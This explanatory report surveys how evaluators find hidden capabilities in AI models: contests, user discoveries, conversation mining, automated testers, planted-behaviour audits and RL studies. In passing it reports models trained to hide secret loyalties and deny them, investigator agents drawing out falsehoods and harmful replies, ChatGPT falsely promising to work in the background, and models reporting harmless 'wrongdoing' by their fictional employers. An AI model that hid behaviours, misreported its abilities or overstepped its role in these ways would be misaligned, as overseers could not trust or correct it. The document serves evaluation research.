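| CAI (a start-up) | about 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable (an individual) | 17 hours | 19 | did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code | existing product with a suitable prompt | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | earlier in-house design | 14 | 2 |

CAI finished 20th of 403 teams in the first contest and 859th of 8,129 in the second. These ranks somewhat overstate its performance, because more than half the registered teams in each contest solved nothing.

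Petrov and Volkov write that the results far exceeded their expectations, and they recommend prizes as a cheap way to find overlooked capabilities. The first contest showed that their original estimate was too low. But Palisade's React&Plan agent solved 14 problems instead of the expected 10, so the problems were probably easier for AI than Petrov and Volkov had thought. Palisade's other agent, a commercial product with a suitable prompt, solved as many problems as the best outside entrant. The organisers could therefore have discovered most of what the contest revealed by trying a second agent themselves.

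The second contest is better evidence for inviting outsiders. Palisade's agents did badly partly because their scaffolds couldn't interact with external machines, which left them almost no chance on about 41 of the 62 problems, however many times they tried. If Palisade had run the only AI entries, the best AI score would have been 5 instead of 20. The scaffold doesn't explain the whole gap, since Palisade's best agent also solved at most 5 of the roughly 21 problems that didn't need another machine.

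The $7,500 covers only the prizes. At $50 an hour, CAI's 500 hours of work would have cost $25,000, although its developers could also use the agent for other purposes. Prizes also don't guarantee a wide range of entrants. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted. CAI and the individuals who entered had contacted the organisers on their own initiative.

Petrov and Volkov also list earlier test results that later work overturned. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of software weakness. Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On another hacking benchmark, InterCode-CTF, the highest reported score was 40% until Palisade reached 92% after five weeks of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to get better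 hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had measured.

These cases show that large misses happen, but not how often. People publish when they overturn a low score, but seldom when they try for five weeks and get the same result. All the examples also concern hacking, where an agent's success is easy to verify. A contest to find overlooked skill in an area like legal advice would need expensive judges.

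Some open calls in 2026 followed a similar plan. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* offered $58,000 to people who built bots to predict real events without human help. OpenAI and Anthropic provided credits for their models, and entrants had to be willing to share their code or describe how their bot worked. This requirement helps elicitation because others can learn which design got the most out of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) instead offered up to $25,000 for finding a gap in the model's safeguards, so it rewarded red-teaming rather than the discovery of new skills.

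### Skills that users noticed

A far larger and more varied group of people tries a model after its release. Users found the chess skill of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at this stage. A more recent case began with the journalist Kelsey Piper, who keeps private tests for new models. In one, she pastes in some of her unpublished writing and asks who wrote it.

When a writer tested whether AI models could identify her from her text, earlier models usually guessed wrong, but in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 named her. Her article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, describes how it recognised text from her school years and in genres she had never published in. According to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026), she asked a friend to repeat the test on another computer, and also ran it through the programming interface, which gave the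 model no information about her account. Both tests gave the same answer.

Others soon tried it. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the published book in training. Semafor adds that Claude failed to identify people who had published nothing under their real names. In *Claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the model identified one blogger from a long extract but not from much shorter ones.

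These reports make it very likely that the model can identify some writers from their text. They don't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many people tried the test, got a wrong answer and didn't mention it. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* calls the results "anecdata" for this reason. We would also need to know how often the model names Piper when somebody else wrote the text. A simple study could collect unpublished passages of equal length from a few hundred writers, some well known and some not, and record every answer the model gives.

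Users may also not have been the first to discover this skill. By March 2026, *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (Schneier, 2026) had already described research in which AI agents identified people from their anonymous posts. Those agents worked out details such as where a person lived and then searched the web, while Piper only pasted in a passage and asked for a name. So researchers knew of a related skill, and Anthropic may have tested for this one privately. If nobody had tested for it, the miss was a gap in test coverage rather than a false negative.

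An earlier case has a similar complication. In April 2025, TechSpot reported that users had found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini particularly good at working out where a photo was taken. Tech Edition (2025) noted that OpenAI's safety report on the two models didn't mention this use. But PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) reports that when journalists asked about privacy, OpenAI listed identifying locations in emergencies among the models' benefits. OpenAI may therefore have known about the skill but not thought to report it.

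Because Piper repeats the same private test on each new model, she knew that earlier models had failed it and could recognise the change at once. A casual user who first tried the test in April 2026 might have assumed that models could always do it.

Safeguards can make it harder to discover missed capabilities after a model's release. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations couldn't fully test Claude Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts and passed others to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this happened every time. A tester who didn't notice would have recorded Opus 4.8's results as Fable 5's.

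### Searching real conversations for failures

Developers can also look for surprises in the conversations people have with their products. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. A reasoning model first looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It then considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and gives quotations as evidence. Finally, models group the cases to find common problems.

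In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for a small program to delete data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without offering a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and gave delivery times, so the user waited for hours.

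Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour. This narrows the search only a little. If 2% of other conversations broke a rule, about 4% of these would, so finding violations still depends mostly on the model that judges the conversations. OpenAI checked several judges against human experts, and newer ones did better, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. Problems were more common in the collection used for this check than in ordinary traffic, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the results in real use.

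OpenAI also reports that the method reproduced known differences between its models, such as GPT-5's less friendly tone. This is reasonable evidence that the judges detect real differences, but weaker evidence that they find problems nobody knew about. The individual cases suggest that they sometimes do.

The method would rarely find an unexpected skill, because it starts from unhappy users. Someone who gets surprisingly good help will probably be pleased or carry on without comment. This is especially worrying for dangerous skills, since a person who wanted harmful help and got it would have no reason to complain. The judges also have written rules against which to check bad behaviour, but no equivalent list of what a model should be unable to do.

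A developer could adapt the method to search instead for phrases that express surprise, such as "How did you know that?". Many results would be trivial, because people are often surprised by things that models have done for years. A second model could filter these out by giving the same requests to older models and keeping only the cases where the older models fail. Piper's test worked in much the same way.

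### Estimating what nobody found

Different probers may get different results from the same model, and even one team may struggle to repeat its own success. UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. It has therefore standardised how its teams run and record their experiments. This makes results easier to compare, but teams that follow the same procedure may all miss the same capabilities. A sensible compromise would be to standardise the records and let people choose what to try.

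The harder problem is that a list of discoveries doesn't say how many skills remain undiscovered. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution can be adapted. Two teams probe the same model without talking to each other. If the first finds *a* skills, the second finds *b*, and *c* skills appear on both lists, an estimate of the total is

*N* = *ab*/*c*.

Suppose the first team finds 12 unexpected skills and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain.

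This estimate assumes that every skill is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently, but neither is likely. Both teams will list the obvious skills, which raises *c* and makes the total look too small. Teams with similar training and habits will also overlap more than chance would predict. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. It is more informative when the teams differ as much as possible, such as a group of security engineers and a group of novelists, but even then it can't account for skills that neither group would think to try.

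## Can AI models write the tests that people do not think of?

People can test a model only slowly, but a language model can write thousands of tests for a few hundred dollars, so researchers have built systems in which one model tests another. It is unclear whether these systems can find skills that appear only in unfamiliar forms, because the model that writes the tests learned from human text.

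### One model explores another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the model that writes the tests the scientist and the model being tested the subject. The same model can play both roles. Their system, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), repeats a loop and then writes a report:

1. ACD keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". The scientist receives the code of an earlier task that the subject passed, with summaries of others.
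2. The scientist proposes a new "task family" as a short Python program. The program contains the data for two similar tasks, the instructions for the subject and a scoring function that returns 0 or 1. If code can't check the answer, the function asks GPT-4o to judge it.
3. The scientist checks its draft in up to five rounds. It sees how the subject did and can fix mistakes or change the difficulty.
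4. Another model turns a description of the task into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. ACD finds the five closest tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new".
5. The subject attempts the task five times, and ACD records a success if it reaches a pass mark of 60%.
6. After thousands of rounds, ACD sorts the tasks into clusters, and the scientist writes a report on the subject's strengths and weaknesses.

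In one published example, GPT-4o was both the scientist that wrote the task and the subject that attempted it. The subject had to take the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.", reverse the order of the words, capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". The task passed the novelty filter, and GPT-4o answered "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The". ACD recorded a failure, which Lu and colleagues present as surprising, because GPT-4o seems to have left out the last step.

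But GPT-4o's answer may be right. The second step turns "dog" into "Dog", so a case-sensitive program would find no "dog" to replace in the third step and return the same text as GPT-4o. Most people would probably still expect "Cat.", so the task is ambiguous, and the scientist's checks did not catch this.

### What the first runs found

With GPT-4o in both roles, ACD produced 1,330 new tasks in 5,000 rounds. The tasks fell into 25 clusters, which ranged from logic puzzles to recipes and contracts. About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end. The experiment cost $450, or about 34 cents for each task that ACD kept. Lu and colleagues report about 10 cents per task, which is actually the cost per round.

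People recruited online judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also marked the subject's answers, which allowed a check on the automatic scoring. Precision is the share of answers passed by ACD that people also passed, and recall is the share of answers passed by people that ACD also passed. The usual way to combine them is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which equals 1 when the two sets of marks agree perfectly. ACD scored 0.86 overall but did worse on tasks that people rated very difficult. People passed far fewer answers as the difficulty rose, while ACD's pass rate hardly changed. ACD therefore probably credited GPT-4o with some successes on hard tasks that it had not earned. The reviewers had at most two minutes per task, so some of the mistakes on hard tasks may be theirs.

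One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight looks like such a case. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views. On the natural reading, the front view shows a square four units high with a triangle three units high on top, for a total height of seven. The side view gives a total height of five, so no such object exists. GPT-4o described a pyramid three units high with a "total height" of five, and ACD marked the answer correct.

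ACD also made the opposite mistake. In one task, GPT-4o correctly calculated the volume of a cone with its top cut off (10 units high, with radii of 5 and 3) as 490π/3, but the judge failed it. The instructions asked for every step, but ACD scores only the text after "Answer:", so the judge may have failed GPT-4o for leaving out the working. If so, the test's format caused a false negative.

ACD also could not pick out the surprising results. The online reviewers said 37% of the results surprised them, which was too many to be useful, and GPT-4o's own predictions of what people would find surprising were unreliable. Lu and colleagues chose the examples for their paper by hand. A person would still have to notice an unexpected skill among the 1,330 tasks.

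Changing the scientist had a large effect. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scientist and GPT-4o as subject, ACD kept 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o in both roles covered mostly the same topics as each other, so an evaluator will probably get more variety from a second scientist than from a second run with the same one. But nine of Sonnet's 46 clusters have "quantum" in their names, including "quantum-inspired" music and storytelling. Although these topics are unusual, the subject still reads a question and writes an answer.

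### Later systems

ACD's published results concern models from 2024. Its direct successor, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), extends the loop so that the models change along with the tasks. The system merges models to make new ones, keeps those that pass tasks the others fail, and makes tasks harder or easier depending on how many models pass them. Because it uses small open models, it doesn't show what ACD would find in the leading models of 2026.

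Eight of the resulting 7-billion-parameter models together outperformed a single 72-billion-parameter model by 9.8% on benchmark questions, counting a question as solved if any of the eight got it right. They outperformed one ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, asked eight times, by only 0.6%. So most of the gain came from having eight attempts, as with many of the agent teams that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited.

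The system discards any task that no model solves. This removes broken tasks, but also sound tasks that the models could solve only with a tool or in another notation, which are the tasks that matter for finding hidden skills.

Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, tried to reduce the number of tests. They had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 78 skills and write 8,529 tasks. Their method places each skill at a point *z*, based on the embedding of its description, and estimates the subject's score there, *f*(*z*), from its scores on nearby skills. One version then tests the skill with the most uncertain estimate:

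next skill = the untested *z* with the largest variance of *f*(*z*).

This saves effort if skills with similar descriptions have similar scores, as they often do within mathematics. But "continue this chess game record" and "suggest the next chess move" have similar descriptions, and in 2023 a model could do much better at one than at the other. The method would test one of them, predict a similar score for the other and use the remaining tests on other skills. A strange score wouldn't lead to further tests either, because in this kind of statistical model, with its settings fixed, the variance depends only on which points have been tested.

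Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, let a model change the scoring scheme itself. They scored 49 models on how well they give emotional support, starting with seven qualities. In each round, a model suggested adding or dropping a quality or a scenario. The system accepted a change only if it raised the product of four numbers between 0 and 1. These measured how well the scores separated the models, how stable the scores were, whether they held up on new scenarios and how little they duplicated one another.

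The scheme grew to 11 qualities, then stopped after four rounds without improvement. By then, the model had suggested the same rejected quality, about uncertainty, five times. This is only one experiment in one field, but it suggests that a model left to think of new things to measure can soon start repeating itself.

The most interesting result came from a quality that people had written, knowing when not to give advice. GPT-5 scored 2.4 points lower on it than GPT-4.1, on a ten-point scale. A simple instruction to listen instead of solving the problem raised GPT-5's score by 3.5 points, above GPT-4.1's usual level, so GPT-5 evidently had the skill but didn't show it by default. The model that revised the scheme tried to drop this quality in six separate rounds, and the formula rejected the change each time.

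### What do other automated testers look for?

Most automated testers search for bad behaviour. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write 154 sets of test questions. One finding was that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. The researchers still had to decide which behaviours to ask about.

*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from an existing benchmark. One model analyzes which questions another got right and wrong, proposes a possible weakness and writes new questions to test for it. The system keeps the questions that the second model gets wrong and groups them by theme. It found hundreds of weaknesses, such as o3-mini's tendency to make things up when a prompt repeated false claims. This search can't reveal a hidden skill, because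 it discards the successes. It could also lead to false negatives if someone takes a failure on a deliberately awkward question as proof that the skill is missing.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model to work backwards from a response to a prompt that produces it. If *x* is the prompt and *y* the response they want, the training rewards

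average log *P*(*y* | *x*) + *β*₁ × (variety of prompts) + *β*₂ × (average log *P*(*x*)).

The first term is high when the prompt makes the response likely. The second rewards variety in the prompts, so that the investigator does more than instruct the target to repeat something. The third favours prompts to which the target model assigns high probability, which keeps them readable. The trained investigators made the target state falsehoods in 85% of cases, and obtained harmful responses for every request in one test set.

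The third term pushes the search away from unusual notations. Suppose each token in an ordinary 20-token prompt has a probability of one in 10, and each token in a 20-token cipher prompt has a probability of one in 1,000. If *β*₂ is 1 and we ignore variety, the cipher prompt scores higher only if it makes the response more than 10⁴⁰ times as likely as the ordinary prompt does. A smaller *β*₂ would reduce this penalty, but someone must still specify what response to look for, which is difficult when nobody suspects the skill.

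Anthropic released a more open-ended tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an auditor model acts it out with the model being tested, simulating the users and tool results. The auditor can go back and try a different approach, and a judge model then scores the conversation. For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 situations. Some models tried to report wrongdoing by their fictional employers, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

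Petri can find behaviour that its users didn't expect, but people still choose the starting situations, and the judge checks for things like deception and flattery. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 situations, along with measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise.

Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps, in which models study the behaviour, invent situations that might bring it out, act them out and score the results. In a test with ten implanted quirks, Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original for nine. The tenth was self-promotion, which the original model already showed about as often as the altered one.

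The choice of tester mattered even when the situations stayed the same. One altered model was supposed to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. It scored about six points higher on this than the original model with most testers, but only about one point higher with GPT-5, so an evaluator who used only GPT-5 might have missed the quirk.

### Which unfamiliar forms can a machine reach?

As Lu and colleagues built it, ACD can reach only part of one of the four forms in this table.

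| Where the skill shows | Can ACD reach it? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| With tools | No. The subject writes one reply and can't run anything. | Run the subject in a scaffold with real tools |
| In an unusual encoding | Partly. The instructions can use any notation, but always in a chat message. | Also test plain continuation and other formats |
| In internal states | No. The scoring function receives only the final answer. | Give it the model's probabilities or activations |
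| In a group | No. Each test has one subject. | Run several copies and score the joint result |

Other systems already test how models use tools. *SecProbe* (2026) writes cybersecurity tasks for coding agents and runs the agents in real scaffolds. It concentrates on the levels of difficulty where the agents' ability is least certain, and needed 244 tasks to reach a set precision, versus 328 when it chose tasks at random. In Petri, the auditor makes up the tools' results. This can show whether a model would use a tool, but it is a poor way to test whether real feedback lets the model solve a problem. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs and described an add-on that runs tests in a model's real scaffold.

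Unusual encodings are a harder case. The scientist can write a task in base 9 or Morse code if it thinks of doing so, but ACD's embedding is based mainly on what a task is about, so an old skill in a new notation will probably look like a near-duplicate. It might still pass the filter if the result is new, since GPT-4o also considers whether the subject succeeded. The scientist also has instructions to check for ways to succeed that it didn't intend. This helps prevent cheating, but it could also remove something useful, because an unexpected method may be a sign of an unexpected skill.

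Because the scientist was trained on human text, it is also easy to mistake an old task for a new one. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved a 17-clue variant of a famous logic puzzle, and that they couldn't find this variant online. The version in their appendix has 15 clues and is almost word for word the "zebra puzzle" that *Life International* published in 1962, including the cigarette brands, so GPT-4o could have memorized the answer to that version.

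On the other hand, human text describes far more ciphers, notations and working methods than any one tester knows. A model can combine them in ways nobody has tried, and it learns about new kinds of skill as researchers publish them. Training on human text therefore doesn't confine a model to the tests a particular team would write. The more immediate problem is that ACD rewards new topics but barely changes the form of the test.

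One solution would be to judge novelty by results instead of wording. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) asks whether statistical methods could discover capabilities by breaking a model's behaviour into basic components. In a simple version, two tasks would count as different if models that did well on one often did badly on the other. The two chess prompts would count as different even if their descriptions were similar. ACD would have to run each task on several models before deciding whether to keep it, which would take more compute.

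Another approach relies very little on human ideas, because nobody has to name a behaviour in advance. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes earlier work by Mack and Turner, who searched for small changes to a model's activations that would alter its later activations as much as possible. Such a search could reveal a behaviour that no question would, but somebody would still have to recognise it as a skill, and the method works only with access to the model's internals.

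### Trying every task in many formats

Defenders of automated testing can reply that varying a task's format takes no imagination. A program could present each of ACD's 1,330 tasks in 20 ways, for example with and without code, as a chat or a continuation, or to one agent or three. Models can also help design these arrangements, as Qian and colleagues showed with scaffolds.

The reply is right about the cost of short written tasks. Twenty formats would mean 26,600 tests, which would cost about $2,400 even at 9 cents each, the price of a full round of ACD. But for long agent tasks, trying each version once would cost $266,000 at AISI's average of $10 per long attempt.

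So many tests would also produce many lucky successes. Suppose a model gets a task right 20% of the time, whatever the format. In any one format, it would have about a 6% chance of getting at least three of five attempts right. Across 20 formats, it would have about a 70% chance of doing so in at least one. An evaluator would therefore have to repeat every apparent discovery with fresh attempts before calling it a hidden skill.

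### Planting a skill and looking for it

The best way to compare these methods would be to hide known skills in models and count how many each method finds. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closest in *AuditBench*, although they planted behaviours instead of skills. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each version and made ten guesses at its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

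| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and conversations recorded by Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and plain text continuation, with another model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Three unusual formats, including plain continuation, in which GPT-3.5 played good chess, did no better than chat until a second model wrote prompts for them in bulk. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't try bulk prompts in ordinary chat, so the gain may have come from the number of prompts, the format or both.

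The recordings from Petri lowered the investigator's overall success rate but helped it find some behaviours. With them, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. It found a preoccupation with animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. An investigator using both methods would probably find more than one using either alone.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Bulk continuation prompts found it in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned it from documents describing it. They helped much less when the model had learned it from example conversations, especially after stronger training against confessing. Any figure for how many hidden skills a method finds will also depend on how people hid them.

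To test for hidden skills, researchers could invent a small written language that no existing model knows and train copies of a model to translate it. One group of copies would show the skill only when the model could use a certain tool. Others would show it only in an odd notation, only in the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, or only when two copies exchanged messages. The researchers would have to check that each skill works in its own form and fails in the ordinary one. They would also need copies with similar training but no hidden skill, to count false alarms.

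People, ACD, an auditing agent and a version of ACD that varies the format would then search the same models with the same budget, without knowing what was hidden. To distinguish reliably between a method that finds half the skills and one that finds a fifth, the researchers would need about 40 models for each form. (Models locked by a password, which show a skill only when the prompt contains it, would be easier to make. But they would mostly test whether someone can guess a password.)

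People would choose the hiding places in this experiment, so researchers would learn little from it about forms that nobody has imagined. Testing whether models can find skills that users discovered by accident could help. For instance, researchers could have a model whose training data ended before September 2023 explore gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The exploring model could not have read about the other model's chess skill, so if it found the skill, it would have done so without help from the people who discovered it first.

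## When does extra help reveal a skill, and when does it supply one?

A search through many prompts, tools and formats will produce some false discoveries, because any technique that can uncover a hidden skill can also create one or make one seem to exist. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to movements his trainer didn't know he was making.

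An evaluator can also give the answer away without noticing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single French words into English. It is fair to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, because the model still has to know the words, but not to put a French–English dictionary in the prompt, because that supplies the skill.

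### Hiding a skill behind a password

Fine-tuning is harder to judge than a dictionary, because nobody normally knows what the model could do before it was fine-tuned. So Greenblatt and colleagues built models with a known hidden skill. They trained each one to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, using the model's score with the password as the ceiling.

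On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a letter from A to D carries much less information than a whole program.

One reason to doubt that the examples taught the skill is that the weak model, usually Pythia-1B, had trained on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems. In mathematics that was about 1,250 problems, and Pythia-1B was still very bad at them. But a larger model can learn more from the same examples, so this isn't a perfect control.

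Transfer is better evidence that extra help revealed a skill, because examples from one area of mathematics can't contain much of the skill needed in another. Examples from one area restored performance in the others, often even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password. However, examples from an area the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

The methods failed in several ways:

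- Examples from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, often left performance far below the ceiling, however many there were.
- When the task was to explain bugs in code, even good examples left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, recovered most of the skill in coding but did poorly in mathematics. The locked model almost never produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward.

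Real hidden skills may be harder to recover than password-locked ones, because a password is a simple switch and the researchers had trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it. In a toy task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the skill as models that got it later.

### Does reinforcement learning add skill?

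Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Scores often rise a lot. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new skill or only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do. If it only makes the model more reliable, a low score from the base model, the version before this training, may be a false negative.

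Much of the evidence uses pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a single problem, pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on each independent attempt. The chance of finding a skill with repeated probes follows the same formula.

Here is an invented test with two problems:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
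| Base model, 1 attempt | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Base model, 256 attempts | 99.4% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| After training, 1 attempt | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| After training, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model is twenty times as good with one attempt but much worse with 256, because it has become reliable at A and lost the ability to do B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training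 doesn't enable a model to do anything its base model couldn't. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did improve performance at every number of attempts.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) raises the objection that a model given many attempts can get answers right by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a model without this training got 48% of 50 hard problems right at least once in 192 attempts, but a judge found valid reasoning for only 16%.

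But luck doesn't explain the whole pattern. The model in *Steepest Paths First* had its reasoning mode switched off. With the mode on, it came close to the trained model at large *k*. Yue and colleagues read their base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

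A second objection is that averages hide gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost a larger number that it could solve before. Some of the gains may be chance, since a model with a 0.2% chance per attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. (Chen and colleagues include an analysis of this noise.)

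They also trained a model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder tests. This is better evidence that training can extend what a model solves. But their final method, which concentrates on such problems, produced small gains. Pass@256 rose by 10 points on AIME 2025, or three problems out of 30, and by at most 0.4 points on three larger tests.

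The most detailed recent comparison supports Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from and divided each gain into three parts. "Finishing" means answering before the token budget runs out, and "reliability" means being right more often after finishing. "Reach" is the gain from solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss from the reverse.

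Four of the starting models often ran out of tokens before finishing their answers. On physics problems, the trained versions of these four gained 7.8 points from finishing more answers and 0.2 from reliability. The trained versions of the other sixteen gained 0.2 points from finishing more answers and 3.2 from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets.

Yang then examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. In the largest group, of 121 cases, the starting model solved 87 when it had 56 more attempts. In another 22, the difference disappeared when Yang ran the models again, and in nine, the models differed only in the form of the answer. The remaining three were real differences in physics. Two cases from the other group were also real differences, so the total was only five of the 144.

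These results may not carry over to larger models or much longer training. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and distillation had already widened what the starting models could do. Yang's main physics set also left out problems that one base model never solved, which limits how much reach it could measure. However, reach was also small on 671 unfiltered problems.

Evidence from inside models is mixed. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training and clear by the end. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that training only changes which answers a model gives, although a new feature isn't necessarily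 a new skill.

The two sides may also disagree less than it seems, because greater reliability alone can make new problems solvable in practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a proof needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If the model improves to 95% per step without learning any new kind of step, it succeeds about once in 13.

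Help from a stronger model is more likely to supply a skill. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, then used reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Part of the gain may come from the choice of training problems, since Chen and colleagues raised pass@256 that way without a teacher. But an evaluator who used this method couldn't assume that the model had the final skill before training.

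As with repeated attempts by agents, a base model's rare successes are useful only if somebody can tell them apart from its failures. If nobody can, training makes the skill usable.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

Probes raise the same problem, because a probe may have learned the task from its own training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check for this.

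The main example was identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be a verb and "ran" always an adjective. No language model has learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

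| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, limited to 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes score about equally well on the real task. But the unrestricted network could memorise random labels almost as well as it identified real parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy reveals little about the language model.

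*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Hidden states usually preserve which word the model has just read, which makes the control task's random labels easier to memorise. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the hidden states lack the information.

A good control tests for the shortcut that a probe is most likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a chain of thought would help a model answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main results beat these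 controls.

### How much information did the help carry?

Sometimes a calculation can show that the help didn't supply all the answers. If the help contains less information about the answers than the improvement requires, the model must have contributed the rest.

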